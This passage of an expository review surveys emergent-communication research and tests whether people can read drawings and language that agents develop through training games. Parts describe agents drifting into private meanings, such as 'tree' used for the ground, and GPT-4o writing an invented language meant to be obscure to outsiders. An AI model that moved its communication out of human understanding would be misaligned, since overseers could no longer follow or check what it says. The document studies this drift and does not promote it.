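The pilot suggests that drawings from the object-class games were harder to recognise as a type of object than those from the basic game. With 20 lines, people were right in 23.9% of object-class games. After allowing for guesses, they recognised about 15% of the drawings, compared with about 45% in the basic game. Mihai and Hare had expected the object-class drawings to be easier to recognise, and thought from looking at them that they were.

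A likely reason is that these agents needed only ten drawings, one for each class. The researchers noticed that the drawings became more like symbols, each standing for every photograph in a class. A symbol for birds doesn't have to look much like any particular bird, and if it doesn't look like one, people who haven't learned the symbol have no way to interpret it.

Using 50 lines instead of 20 raised the score in the object-class game from 23.9% to 38.9%. In the basic game, it made little difference to the scores of people without feedback (38.3% and 37.2%), and they chose the right class slightly less often with 50 lines. More lines allow more detail, but not necessarily detail that people can use.

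### Thirty games with feedback

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only with the unreadable drawings, where the score rose from 8.3% (15 right answers out of 180) to 13.9% (25 out of 180). The researchers report p < 0.0001 for this gain, but that seems far too small. A standard test using the averages and spreads for six people per group gives a p-value of about 0.05. Entering 30, the number of games, instead of six, the number of people, would produce the reported value.

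Even 13.9% is not clearly above chance, since random guessing would get at least 25 out of 180 right about 6% of the time. The participants with feedback also chose the right class in 20.0% of games, close to the 19% expected from guessing. It is therefore doubtful that they learned anything about the code.

Participants had little opportunity to learn how the agent draws. The photographs varied from game to game, so a participant could not succeed by remembering individual drawings and would have had to work out a general rule for how the agent turned photographs into lines. Mihai and Hare suggest that 30 games may be too few for this. Participants did try, as most spent between one and two and a half minutes on each of these drawings.

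The object-class games should have been easier to learn. With ten classes and 30 games, about 20 games repeat an earlier class. If the agent had a clear and consistent symbol for each class, a person with a perfect memory could get at least those 20 right, or 67%. With 20 lines, the group with feedback scored 32.2%, 8.3 points more than the group without it. This gain was larger than the one with the unreadable drawings, but it was not significant because scores varied so much between participants. The symbols may have been too variable or too alike for people to learn quickly.

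### How far the pilot can be trusted

Twelve participants is very few for a recognition study. *SEVA* (2023), which studied how people understand sketches by other people, recruited 1,709 participants, who each labelled 64 sketches. The small number of drawings limits the pilot even more, because all participants seem to have seen the same 30 in each setting. If each drawing counts as one observation, the 38.3% rate has a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 56%. People were therefore almost certainly above chance, but the true rate for this sender's drawings could be much lower or higher. Most comparisons between the settings are uncertain for the same reason.

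The drawings in each setting also came from a single training run. When the researchers overlaid drawings from ten runs, the object's main features were consistent but the finer details varied. In the labelled-map test, one trained model in five didn't help people at all, so testing several senders would have been worthwhile in the drawing experiment too.

The likeness may come partly from human labels. The perceptual loss scored drawings using VGG16, which was trained on ImageNet photographs with labels that people chose. Mihai (2022) notes in *Emergent Visual Communication* that the ten STL-10 classes also come from ImageNet, so VGG16 had already learned from people's labels to distinguish these types of object. The agents never saw a label during the game, but human categories had shaped the features that their drawings had to match.

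Mihai and Hare asked whether the drawings were a result of those labels and planned to try a network that had learned from pictures alone. In their next experiment, reported in *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication* (2021), they instead replaced VGG16 with the vision network from CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with text, so its training drew on even more human knowledge. They also tried a second likeness loss, which compares the photograph with four randomly tilted and cropped versions of the drawing. They again showed people ten photographs per drawing in the basic game, and they had CLIP name the class of each drawing.

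| Vision network | Losses | People, right photograph | People, right class | CLIP, right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Game only | 8.3% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| VGG16 | Game and perceptual | 38.3% | 55.6% | 24.0% |
| VGG16 | Game and tilted copies | 34% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| CLIP | Game only | 5.6% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| CLIP | Game and perceptual | 45.3% | 63.3% | 96.4% |
| CLIP | Game and tilted copies | 62.7% | 83.3% | 96.6% |

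(People's scores come from about six participants per row. CLIP's scores cover the 8,000 test photographs, with chance at 10%.)

The 5.6% in the fourth row shows that human knowledge in the vision network is not enough to make drawings readable. The agents also need an incentive to draw things that look like the photograph. When they had one, people did best with the drawings from CLIP, which suggests that human knowledge in the network helps. But neither experiment included a network without such knowledge, so how much it contributed to the 38.3% is unknown.

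Later systems trained on far more pictures and text made by people can draw fairly recognisable things without playing a game. In *PainterBench* (2026), drawings by 14 language models had an average recognisability rating of 0.45, compared with 0.53 for drawings by people.

The last column of the table gives a reason not to replace human judges with a machine. CLIP named the right class for 96.4% of the drawings made with its own network and the perceptual loss, but people chose the right class for only 63.3%. With VGG16 and the same loss, CLIP was right for 24.0% of the drawings and people for 55.6%. The two tasks differ, since CLIP chose among class names and people chose among photographs, but the rankings also disagree. With VGG16, CLIP classified the drawings from the second likeness loss more accurately, while people did slightly worse with them. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that CLIP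 is biased towards drawings that it helped to produce.

### When a rabbit becomes a pair of ears

Other studies have let agents draw over several rounds, and some have used only machine judges. In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2021) studied whether drawings turn into symbols with repeated use, as they do when people play drawing games. Their sender added five strokes at a time for up to seven rounds, and the receiver could answer at any point. The reward shrank by 15% with each extra round, so the agents did better by drawing the most useful strokes first.

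After training, the receiver was right 98% of the time on familiar pictures and almost always answered after the first five strokes. The sender had reduced rabbits to their long ears and giraffes to a vertical stroke for the neck, even when the giraffe in the photograph had its head down. Horses became three vertical lines and a pig a single line on the right. With classes the agents had never seen, the receiver waited for nearly four rounds on average and was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Qiu and colleagues take the longer drawings as a sign that the agents go back to resemblance when they have no established symbol.

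No people judged these drawings. The researchers measured resemblance by the receiver's success with new pictures. To measure how symbolic the drawings were, they trained a version of VGG16 to sort them into 30 classes, and it sorted them more accurately than the original photographs. The result shows that the drawings were consistent and easy for a network to tell apart after training on labelled examples.

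It doesn't show that a stranger could read these drawings. Someone who sees one line on the right of a canvas is unlikely to think of a pig, though they might remember it after being told once. The drawings may well be harder to guess than the early, more detailed ones but easier to learn. An experiment like the pilot, with feedback and more games, could test this.

### People answering questions from a sketch

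Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) involved people in *Emergent Communication in Interactive Sketch Question Answering*. The sender sees a photograph, and the receiver has a question about it, such as what the people in the background are doing. The sender sends a sketch with a limited number of pixels. The receiver sends back boxes marking the areas that matter for the question, and the sender adds detail there.

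The sender started from a network that already turned photographs into line drawings, and the receiver's parts had been trained on sketches from this network. Lei and colleagues trained one sender only to help the receiver answer, one only to make sketches that resembled those line drawings, and one to do both. They measured readability as the CLIP distance between the sketches and the line drawings, and also asked 12 people to rate sketches from 0 (fully understandable) to 1 (impossible to understand).

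| What training rewarded | CLIP distance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.600 |
| Likeness only | 0.12 | 0.478 |

(Lower numbers are better in both columns.)

The sender trained only for correct answers produced sketches as unreadable as those Mihai and Hare got with the game loss alone. CLIP scores and human ratings ranked the three senders in the same order, which Lei and colleagues take as support for the automatic measure, but the two differed greatly on how good the sketches were. CLIP scores put the mixed sender close to the one trained only for likeness, and both far above the one trained only for correct answers. Human raters placed the mixed sender's sketches nearer to "impossible to understand" than to "fully understandable".

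Ratings also depend on what people think they understand, so a second test is more informative. Ten people took the receiver's place and answered questions about 300 pictures. They got 66% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 70% for the machine receiver. They got 40% of the questions about numbers right, compared with the machine's 26%, and 29% of the other questions, compared with its 38%.

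It is hard to tell how much the sketches contributed to the human scores. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would be right half the time, and a person can often guess from the question alone, for instance that a man has two hands. The experiment had no group that answered without seeing a sketch. So although the human scores are close to the machine's overall, they do not show that people could read most of what the sender had drawn.

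### Strangers who share a way of drawing

If agents need an extra loss to make them draw what they see, the designer is partly responsible for the resemblance. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Jooyeon Kim (2026) found that agents' drawings become more like what they see without such a loss if the agents have to communicate with enough partners. Each agent could both draw and interpret drawings, and trained only with members of its own group. The drawings were made of 20 straight lines, as in Mihai and Hare's experiment. Kim then had agents from one group draw for agents from another. The receiver chose among ten pictures, one from each class, and the target was a different picture from the one the sender had seen.

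| Pictures | Group size | Success with strangers | Success within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1 | 22.9% | 95% |
| MNIST | 256 | 89.8% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1 | 15.7% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 46.0% | 60% |

(Chance is 10%. In a group of one, the agent learns by drawing for itself. Training stopped when a group reached the success rate in the last column.)

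In a small group, agents can settle on private habits because each soon adapts to the others. With 256 partners, learning a separate habit for each would take far more training. The training needed grew only in proportion to the size of the group, although the number of possible pairs grew with its square, so the agents seem to have found a way of drawing that worked with everyone. Making the networks more than four times as large did not have this effect. Having many senders share one receiver, or many receivers share one sender, was not enough either, as success with strangers then rose much more slowly.

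All the groups had the pictures they were drawing in common. To measure how closely the drawings resembled these pictures, Kim trained a separate set of senders with a perceptual loss alone and used their drawings as a reference. As groups grew, their drawings became more like the reference drawings, and agents whose drawings were closer to the reference did better with strangers (distance from the reference correlated with success at between −0.50 and −0.74). The agents had thus moved some way from arbitrary signs towards pictures of what they saw.

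The drawings did not change enough for a human observer to notice much. Kim described them as "highly abstract to the human eye", even in the largest groups. All the agents had the same network design and had learned from the same pictures, so they may have converged on features that are easy for that kind of network to detect, which need not be the ones that people look for. Kim did not test people, so it is unknown whether they would find a drawing from a group of 256 agents any easier to match than one from an agent that had only drawn for itself.

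## What happens when agents trained with each other are paired with people

Kim's sketching agents had to invent a way of drawing before strangers could interpret their sketches. Other researchers started their agents with English words from human captions or conversations, then trained them to win a game with an artificial partner. People should understand these agents much better than agents with bare symbols, because they already know the words. But the agents can drift away from ordinary English while their scores go up, because the reward depends only on what the artificial partner understands.

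### A trained team with a person asking the questions

*Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das and Kottur, 2017) trained two agents to identify a secret picture through conversation. Q-BOT asked questions in English, and A-BOT, which could see the picture, answered them. Both agents first learned from human conversations about photographs and then practised with each other for a reward. After this practice, they did significantly better as a team.

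Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, tested whether the practice also made A-BOT a better partner for people. In their game, GuessWhich, a person took Q-BOT's place, read a machine-written caption of the secret picture, asked nine questions, and then clicked on pictures until they found the right one. The researchers recruited 28 people for each of the two versions of A-BOT, and each person played ten games, for a total of 560.

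Someone clicking at random needs (n + 1)/2 guesses on average to find one picture among n. People needed about 25% fewer, which implies roughly 17 candidates.

| Who asked the questions | A-BOT before practice | A-BOT after practice |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Q-BOT before practice | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Q-BOT after practice | 4.7 | 4.7 |

(Average number of guesses needed to find the picture. Fewer is better.)

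When a person replaced the practised Q-BOT as the practised A-BOT's partner, the number of guesses rose from 4.7 to 7.2. People did no better with the practised A-BOT than with the earlier version (p = 0.44), and they rated the two about equally on accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that progress in teams of agents does not seem to predict progress in teams with people.

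The table supports a narrower conclusion, because practice improved the agent team mainly by improving Q-BOT, the agent that the person replaced. The human experiment therefore did not test the part of the team that had improved most. Changing only A-BOT saved the agent teams at most 0.3 guesses. The human experiment could not have detected such a small gain, because its margins of error include a saving of about 0.4 guesses. The results with people and with agents are therefore compatible.

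Some of Q-BOT's skill was also specific to its partner. Das and Kottur found that it learned to ask questions A-BOT was good at answering. People asked their own questions, mostly yes-or-no questions, and had only ten games to discover A-BOT's strengths.

The choice of pictures may have given Q-BOT a further advantage. The researchers chose each secret picture because a vision network represented it as typical of its category, then picked distractors at various distances around it. Q-BOT guesses by predicting the secret picture's features, so if it predicted average features, it might rank the secret picture highly without learning much from the answers.

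Cogswell, Lu and colleagues also point out in *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) that the opening caption leaves little for the conversation to add. If people relied mostly on the caption, even a much better A-BOT would have made little difference to their scores.

### How "tree" can come to mean the ground

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tests drift more directly. It uses a referential game in which the sender writes a sentence describing the target, one of two clip-art scenes of two children. One sender learned to write "the tent is in the tree" about a scene with no tent in a tree. According to the researchers, it was using "tree" to refer to the ground.

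In a simplified example of how this can happen, both scenes show a tent on the ground. The sentence "the tent is on the ground" is true but doesn't help the receiver choose between them, so the receiver has to guess and is right half the time. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, so the sentence earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average.

Now suppose the sender sometimes writes "tree" instead, and happens to do this slightly more often when the target has a wide stretch of bare grass. After each round, training moves the receiver towards the correct answer, whatever the sentence means in English, so the receiver starts to connect "tree" with bare grass. Once the receiver is right 60% of the time, the false sentence earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, more than the true one. The sender then uses it more often, which gives the receiver more examples to learn from. At 90% accuracy, the false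 sentence earns 0.8.

The sentence is grammatical, but a person who reads it looks for a tent in a tree, doesn't find one in either scene, and has to guess. If the distractor contains a large tree, the person may do worse than chance.

Drift can also occur when every sentence is true. In one test game, the sender wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, yet the trained receiver chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair may have come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat, or even to signal a difference in pixel brightness. They call this pragmatic drift, because the partners add a private meaning to the sentence's literal one.

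To isolate this effect, one experiment had the sender choose from captions that people had written for the target. These captions were fluent and accurate, so only the sender's choice among them could carry a private meaning. When training adjusted only how the sender chose, the trained receiver scored 88% and people scored 92%. When training could also adjust both agents' vision networks, the receiver's score rose to 96% and the human score fell to 88%.

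Most of this change comes from the agents' score, which rose eight points, while people's fell four. If each human score rests on 400 judgements, as in the main experiment, chance could produce a fall of about that size. The result is still informative because the training that improved the agents' score did not help people.

### Scores with the training partner and with people

In the main experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues compared several ways of combining English with practice in the game. They collected 400 human judgements for each sender but don't state how many people took part. They mixed messages from different senders within a session so that people would not learn one sender's habits. The scores therefore measure how well people understood the messages without practice.

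| How the sender learned | Receiver from training | People | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only, with invented symbols | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% | −1 |
| Captions first, then the game | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the caption model | 79% | 69% | 10 |
| Captions and game together, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% | 23 |
| Captions and game together, equal weights | 90% | 69% | 21 |
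| Choosing among captions by learned preference | 92% | 81% | 11 |
| Choosing among captions by predicted success | 83% | 86% | −3 |

(Results for similar pairs of scenes. Chance is 50%. A negative drop means that people did better than the trained receiver.)

The sender that learned only from the game scored highest with its own receiver and lowest with people, who were right exactly half the time. The relabelling argument predicts this result for symbols with no anchor.

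Game training can lower people's scores even when the sender starts from English. A sender trained only to write captions scored 78% with people. When the game's reward could change the network that wrote the captions, scores with people fell to between 62% and 71%, while scores with the trained receivers rose.

Without a penalty for departing from its original English, one sender repeated "camping" over and over. The penalty made its sentences much more normal and raised the human score by seven points, but lowered the score with the trained receiver by three. Giving more weight to captions in the mixed training also made the sentences more fluent, but the human score fell from 71% to 69%, so fluency alone is a poor guide to whether people will understand a sender.

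### Protecting the English from the reward

The two methods in the last rows of the table prevent the game from changing how the sender writes. A fixed caption model produces 20 possible captions for the target, and training only affects which of them the sender chooses.

The more successful method, which the researchers call a noisy channel, gives each caption s the score

score(s) = p(target | s, both scenes) × p(s | target).

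The sender scores each caption by multiplying its estimate of the chance that the receiver will pick the target after reading the caption by the probability that the caption model assigns to that caption for the target. Suppose "Mike is sitting on the ground" has a probability of 0.5 but applies to both scenes, so its estimated chance of success is also 0.5. Its score is 0.25. If "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" has a probability of only 0.3 but a 0.95 estimated chance of success, it scores 0.285, and the sender chooses it.

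With this method, people were right 86% of the time, eight points more than with captions alone (p < 0.005). No other sender without access to human-written captions did significantly better than the caption model. But the method lowered the score with the trained receiver to 83%, 15 points less than with the invented code.

The other method learns a preference among captions without separately estimating how the receiver will respond. It did better with the trained receiver (92%) but worse with people (81%), and it produced the drifted use of "tree". Even a fixed caption model will produce some wrong captions among its 20 samples, and the sender can learn to use a wrong caption as a private signal.

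Human receivers could still have been more accurate. They were right in 97% of cases when people chose the most useful of the existing captions for a scene, although this figure comes from only 50 rounds.

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a receiver on human-written captions selected to distinguish the target from the distractor, then kept it fixed while using it to reward new senders. If the receiver never learns that "tree" can mean the ground, a sender has less reason to use the word that way. With the penalty described above, the sender that learned captions first rose from 69% to 75% with people, and the one that chose captions by preference rose from 81% to 86%. The best sender hardly changed (86% to 87%), and the one with mixed training fell from 71% to 68%. With 400 judgements per sender, differences of less than about six points could be due to chance, so the evidence is encouraging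 but not conclusive.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that a fixed receiver largely prevents drift in meaning, but that a sender may still learn to exploit statistical anomalies in the receiver's behaviour.

Cogswell and colleagues designed an agent that asks questions, a role not tested in GuessWhich, so that training would not degrade its English. They split the agent into a planner, which chooses what to ask about, and a speaker, which puts the question into words. The planner passes its choice to the speaker as a small set of discrete codes. Both parts first learned from questions that people had written about pairs of pictures. The researchers then froze the speaker and used the reward to train only the planner.

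The games had two, four or nine candidates, and the researchers tested the agents with machine and human answerers. An agent without game training asked clear questions that often didn't help it find the picture. An agent whose wording could change learned the game but drifted from intelligible English. The split agent adapted to new games better than the untrained agent, and its language stayed more intelligible than that of the agent whose wording could change.

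### Practising with a changing set of partners

Practice with many partners helped Kim's sketching agents communicate with strangers. It might also keep agents' language closer to ordinary English, which Gupta and colleagues tested with people.

They argued that a fixed group of agents is not varied enough, because its members gradually adapt to each other and settle on the same private conventions. Their solution was to add new partners throughout training. They trained a general sender and a general receiver, each against a growing collection of past partners, in a repeated cycle:

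1. Add the newest ordinary sender and receiver to the collection, which holds up to 200 agents of each kind.
2. Train the general receiver with all the senders in the collection, and the general sender with all the receivers.
3. Train the newest ordinary sender with the general receiver, and the newest ordinary receiver with the general sender.
4. Train these ordinary agents on human captions again, so that they don't lose their English.

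In the second step, training does not simply reward the general agent for its average success. If θ stands for the agent's current settings and Lₖ for its loss with partner k, training reduces

Σₖ Lₖ(θ − α∇Lₖ(θ)).

The expression in brackets gives the settings that would result from one small adjustment, of size α, to partner k. The agent therefore learns settings from which it can adapt quickly to any of its partners. Before the tests with people, the researchers made a final adjustment using the human captions.

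Forty-five students played as both senders and receivers. In the picture game, they chose among ten photographs, so chance accuracy was 10%. Each sending agent played 1,000 games with human receivers, and each receiving agent played 400 games with human senders. The students did not know who their partner was and never played consecutive games with the same agent, so they could not learn an agent's habits, such as calling cats "onions", to use the researchers' example.

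The agents trained with changing partners did better in both roles than agents trained with a single partner, agents trained with a fixed population, and agents that started with human language and then practiced in the game. Kiela, Foerster and colleagues had described this last approach in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. All these agents had access to the same number of human captions, so extra data can't explain the advantage. The ranking was the same in a second game, in which senders described English sentences in German.

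Gupta and colleagues plotted the human scores without giving the numbers, so the exact drop in accuracy from an artificial partner to a human one can't be calculated. They report that their agents came closer than the others to the scores of two people playing together.

The test with people as senders was probably easier than real use would be. The researchers showed each human description to five other students and kept it only if at least four of them got the same result. They also removed descriptions that differed too much from the picture's existing caption. These filters removed much of the unusual wording that might have confused the receiving agents, which had learned from such captions.

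Human receivers had to deal with the agents' ordinary mistakes as well as drift. For example, one agent described a bear crossing a road as a black dog. Training with more varied partners cannot fix an error like this if all the agents use the same vision network.

Whether training with changing partners lowered agent-only scores depended on how many human captions were available. Agents trained this way scored lower with 2,000 captions, but higher with 5,000, than agents that learned only from the game, without any English, and were scored with their own partners. With enough examples, agents may therefore be able to learn English without doing worse at the game.

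Agents also became less dependent on the partners they had trained with. When the researchers combined senders and receivers from five separate training runs, accuracy barely fell. With agents from a fixed population, accuracy varied a lot between pairings.

Earlier work on question-and-answer agents supports the idea that a variety of partners helps to preserve English. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (2018), people compared conversations from four systems and ranked the coherence of the questions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Agents that had trained together as a single pair had the worst average rank, 3.73. Systems with three answerers or three questioners averaged 2.34 and 1.83, respectively, close to the 2.08 for agents that had learned only from human conversations. But people only read these conversations, so the ranks do not show how well they would have worked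 with the agents.

### Newer models with human partners

Language models start with far more English than these earlier agents, but after practicing with copies of themselves, they can still do worse with people than with those copies. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 negotiate with a copy of itself over how to divide five to seven objects. In the cooperative version, both players earned the same score, which was the total value of the objects to whoever received them. After every 500 games, the researchers trained the model further on its better conversations. Sixty crowd workers then played with models trained on different versions of the game and taken from different stages of training, producing 1,175 conversations.

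| Cooperative game | Copy of the model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a deal, before training | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| Reached a deal, after ten rounds of training | 91.0% | 64.0% |
| Reached a deal that could not be improved for one player without hurting the other, after ten rounds | 89.6% | 38.0% |

Unlike the practice in GuessWhich, this training clearly helped people. The average score in games with a person rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6. A likely reason is that the model learned to follow the rules, which makes it a better partner for anyone. The original model made rule-breaking errors in 56% of cooperative games, and training reduced this to less than 1%.

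But scores with people began to fall before the tenth round of training with copies. By then, pairs reached a deal in only 64% of games, and the best possible average was 15 points, so the score with people can hardly have been above 10. Human mistakes explain some of the failed deals, but Liao and colleagues do not think they explain all of them.

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trained only the sender in simulated games and kept the receiver fixed. It rewarded both success and short messages, then tested the sender with people who chose among four pictures. With photographs, people's success rose by about 16% over repeated games while the messages became 41% shorter. The sender had not trained on any new human conversations, so an artificial receiver can be a useful substitute for a person if it already understands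 English well and cannot adapt to a private code. A pilot in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4o-mini performed similarly to human receivers.

A gap can appear even without joint training. Carmeli and colleagues asked 15 people to pick which of ten made-up flags GPT-4o was describing. The model wrote its descriptions in ordinary English, in a concise language it had invented, or in an invented language meant to be hard for outsiders to understand. Neither the people nor the receiving models in this comparison had seen the invented vocabularies.

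| Language | GPT-4o as receiver | Average of four models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 97% | 80% | 85% |
| Invented, concise | 71% | 47% | 43% |
| Invented, meant to be obscure | 53% | 33% | 31% |

(Chance is 10%.)

People scored 12 points below GPT-4o with ordinary English and 28 points below it with the concise language. But they did about as well as the average model, so the invented languages were not especially hard for humans. GPT-4o may have understood these languages better because it shares the sender's associations or because it is better at the task, though general skill alone does not easily explain why its lead over people grew when the sender stopped using ordinary English.

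## People and machines building a vocabulary together in naming games

In most of the experiments so far, the agents finished developing their code, or their version of English, before people encountered it. In a naming game, a person and a machine can build the vocabulary together, so neither has to decode a finished code. One partner proposes a name for an object, and the other adopts it, rejects it or later proposes a different one. To reach a shared vocabulary, at least one partner must be able to adopt the other's names.

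### Cameras, coloured shapes and invented words

The artificial intelligence researcher Luc Steels began a large public experiment of this kind in 1999. Steels (2015), in *The Talking Heads experiment*, describes pairs of steerable cameras in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris, each pair facing a white board with coloured shapes on it. Software agents travelled between the sites over the internet and took turns controlling the cameras. They were not neural networks, but they started without any words or categories and developed both by playing a guessing game:

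1. The speaker picks a shape and finds something that sets it apart from the others in view, such as being on the left. It sends its word for that property, or makes one up from random syllables if it has none.
2. The hearer interprets the word and points its camera at the shape it thinks the speaker means.
3. If the hearer is wrong, the speaker points at the right shape, and the hearer guesses what the word might have meant.
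4. Both agents adjust the scores of the words they used.

Each agent keeps a score for every pairing of a word with a meaning. Suppose an agent has two words for "left", "wogglesplat" with a score of 0.5 and "bevuwu" with 0.4, and changes scores in steps of 0.1. A successful game with "wogglesplat" raises its score to 0.6 and lowers the score of "bevuwu" to 0.3. A failed game would instead lower "wogglesplat" to 0.4. Agents use words with high scores more often, so a small lead tends to grow until nearly everyone uses the same word.

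Words with two possible meanings take longer to settle. If the speaker points at a red square on the left, the hearer can't tell whether the speaker's word means "red" or "left" until a game in which the red shape is somewhere else. "Bozopite" could mean either "large" or "wide" for a long time because most large shapes were also wide.

The first run lasted four months. Steels, Kaplan and colleagues report in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning* that just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games and created 8,000 words, about 100 of which formed a core vocabulary. Agents generally succeeded in 70% to 80% of games. Random guessing would succeed in a third of games with three shapes in view, as in Steels's examples.

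### What human visitors added to the language

People could create agents on a website, send them to the sites and teach them words. Steels and colleagues estimate that 10,000 to 15,000 people visited the website and that users launched nearly 6,000 agents, including those in a second run in 2000. The website showed the agents' words but not their meanings, because Steels wanted users to work out the language themselves.

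Some of the words people taught became standard. Eight words, including "down" for the bottom of the board and "rouge" for red, made up about 80% of use. A few days into the run, Steels noticed that agents in Paris seemed to be using "green" to mean red, so he started teaching his own agents "rouge". He wasn't sure whether a person could still influence the vocabulary.

Users also taught the agents "gauche" and "links", the French and German words for left, but "wogglesplat" became more common. That word may have come from a user too, since it looks unlike the words the agents invented, such as "kazozo" and "sesubipu". Most agents that knew the French word "droite" took it to mean "right", but "sesubipu" was more common.

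A familiar word helps a human reader only if the agents guess the meaning its teacher had in mind. "Green" meant red, and "empty", one of the eight most common words, meant that a shape was light in colour. A reader relying on English would have misread "empty", whereas "kazozo", which meant green, would not have misled them.

The experiment shows that people can shape a vocabulary while agents are still developing it. Steels and his colleagues did not test how well the users understood the resulting vocabulary. A simple test would have been to show regular users a scene and a word and ask them to pick the shape the word named.

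Letting anyone take part also caused problems in the second run. Some users taught their agents swearwords, and the team removed the words after complaints from the public sites. A group of users then tampered with the system that scheduled the agents. Steels concluded that he had been naive to hope for a benign symbiosis between people and artificial agents. Steels and colleagues attribute the run's early difficulties to too many new agents arriving at once, and report that a shared language eventually emerged.

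In a simulation with 20 agents and 10 meanings, the agents needed pointing to start a shared vocabulary. None formed while pointing was very unreliable, but one formed when pointing improved, and it survived when pointing became unreliable again. Pointing also overcomes the relabelling argument, because it shows directly which object a word stands for.

### Teaching words to a robot dog

In *AIBO's first words*, Kaplan and Steels (2000) moved from populations of agents to a single robot with a human teacher. AIBO was a four-legged robot that Sony sold as an electronic dog. It had a camera, microphones and built-in behaviours such as walking and sitting.

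In one game, the person said a word and the robot performed the behaviour it connected with that word. If it didn't know the word, it tried a behaviour that had no name yet. For example, if the person said "walk" and the robot sat down, the person would tell it that this was "sit", and the robot would store "sit" as the name for that behaviour.

The robot learns even from its mistakes. Each time it hears an unknown word, it learns one name, either for the behaviour the person wanted or for the one it performed. A robot with ten behaviours would therefore need at most ten such rounds to learn all their names, if it heard and remembered every word correctly.

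The robot learned words for objects, such as "ball" and "smiley", and for actions. Objects were harder to recognise than the flat shapes on the Talking Heads boards, because the same ball looked different from each angle and in different light. The researchers also compared this kind of teaching with passive learning, in which the robot collects examples of other people's or robots' conversations and looks for what the uses of a word have in common. Passive learning worked to some extent but was much slower. Steels describes these results qualitatively and gives no accuracy figure to compare with the other experiments.

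The person supplied all the words and so had nothing to decode. This is practical when the person knows the right names. But a robot may be able to detect differences that its teacher can't, and if it only copies the teacher's words, it has no way to name those differences.

### A rule for accepting a partner's name

The Metropolis-Hastings naming game lets both partners contribute what they know. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) sets out its mathematics. Both partners know which object they are naming, but they might see it differently, for example if one sees its shape and the other its colour. They take turns proposing a name, and the listener decides whether to adopt it. There are no distractors to choose among, and neither partner gets a reward or finds out whether a name was right.

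The listener accepts the proposal with probability

r = min(1, P(c | s\*) / P(c | s)).

Here c is the category the listener has assigned to the object, s\* is the proposed name and s is the listener's current name for it. P(c | s) is the listener's estimate, from what it has learned so far, of the probability that an object named s belongs to category c. The listener therefore compares how well the two names fit the category it has assigned.

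Suppose the listener has put a picture in the category "dark". In its experience, 60% of the pictures called A are dark, but only 15% of those called B are. It currently calls this picture A, and the speaker proposes B. The ratio is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so the listener accepts with a probability of 25%. If the listener currently called the picture B and the speaker proposed A, the ratio would be 4. The probability is capped at 1, so the listener would always accept.

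Accepting a poor fit a quarter of the time may look like a mistake, but it lets the speaker's evidence count. The rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution P that is hard to calculate directly. The algorithm proposes a move from a current value z to a new value z\* and accepts it with probability

min(1, [P(z\*) Q(z | z\*)] / [P(z) Q(z\* | z)]),

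where Q(z\* | z) is the probability of proposing z\* from z. In the naming game, P is the probability of each name given what both partners have seen. It is proportional to the speaker's probability for the name multiplied by the name's fit with the listener's category. The proposals follow the speaker's probabilities alone. These appear both above and below the line and cancel out, which leaves only the ratio of the listener's two fits. The listener can therefore apply the rule without knowing what the speaker saw.

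To check this with the example, suppose the speaker's own view of the picture makes A 30% likely and B 70%, and both names are otherwise equally common. Combining the two partners' evidence gives 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 for A and 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 for B, so A should have a probability of 63%. Under the rule, a listener using A switches to B with probability 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, and a listener using B switches to A with probability 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Over many rounds, the listener therefore uses A 0.3/(0.3 + 0.175) = 63% of the time, which matches the combined evidence. A listener that accepted every name would use A 30% of the time, copying the speaker's view, and one that relied only on its own view would use A 80% of the time.

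The guarantee holds only if the speaker chooses names in proportion to their probability, the listener accepts them at the right rate, and both update their categories correctly. A computer can do all of this, but it isn't obvious that a person will.

### Whether people accept names in this way

*Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) tested the rule on 20 people in pairs. The partners sat in separate rooms and saw the same 15 coloured circles, which they first sorted into up to five categories. They then took turns proposing one of five letters as a name for a circle, while the other pressed a button to accept or reject it. Each person made 45 of these accept-or-reject decisions with colours that were hard to sort and 45 with easier ones, for a total of 1,800 across all participants.

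The researchers used each listener's categories to calculate r for every proposal, then fitted a straight line to the decisions:

probability of accepting = a × r + b.

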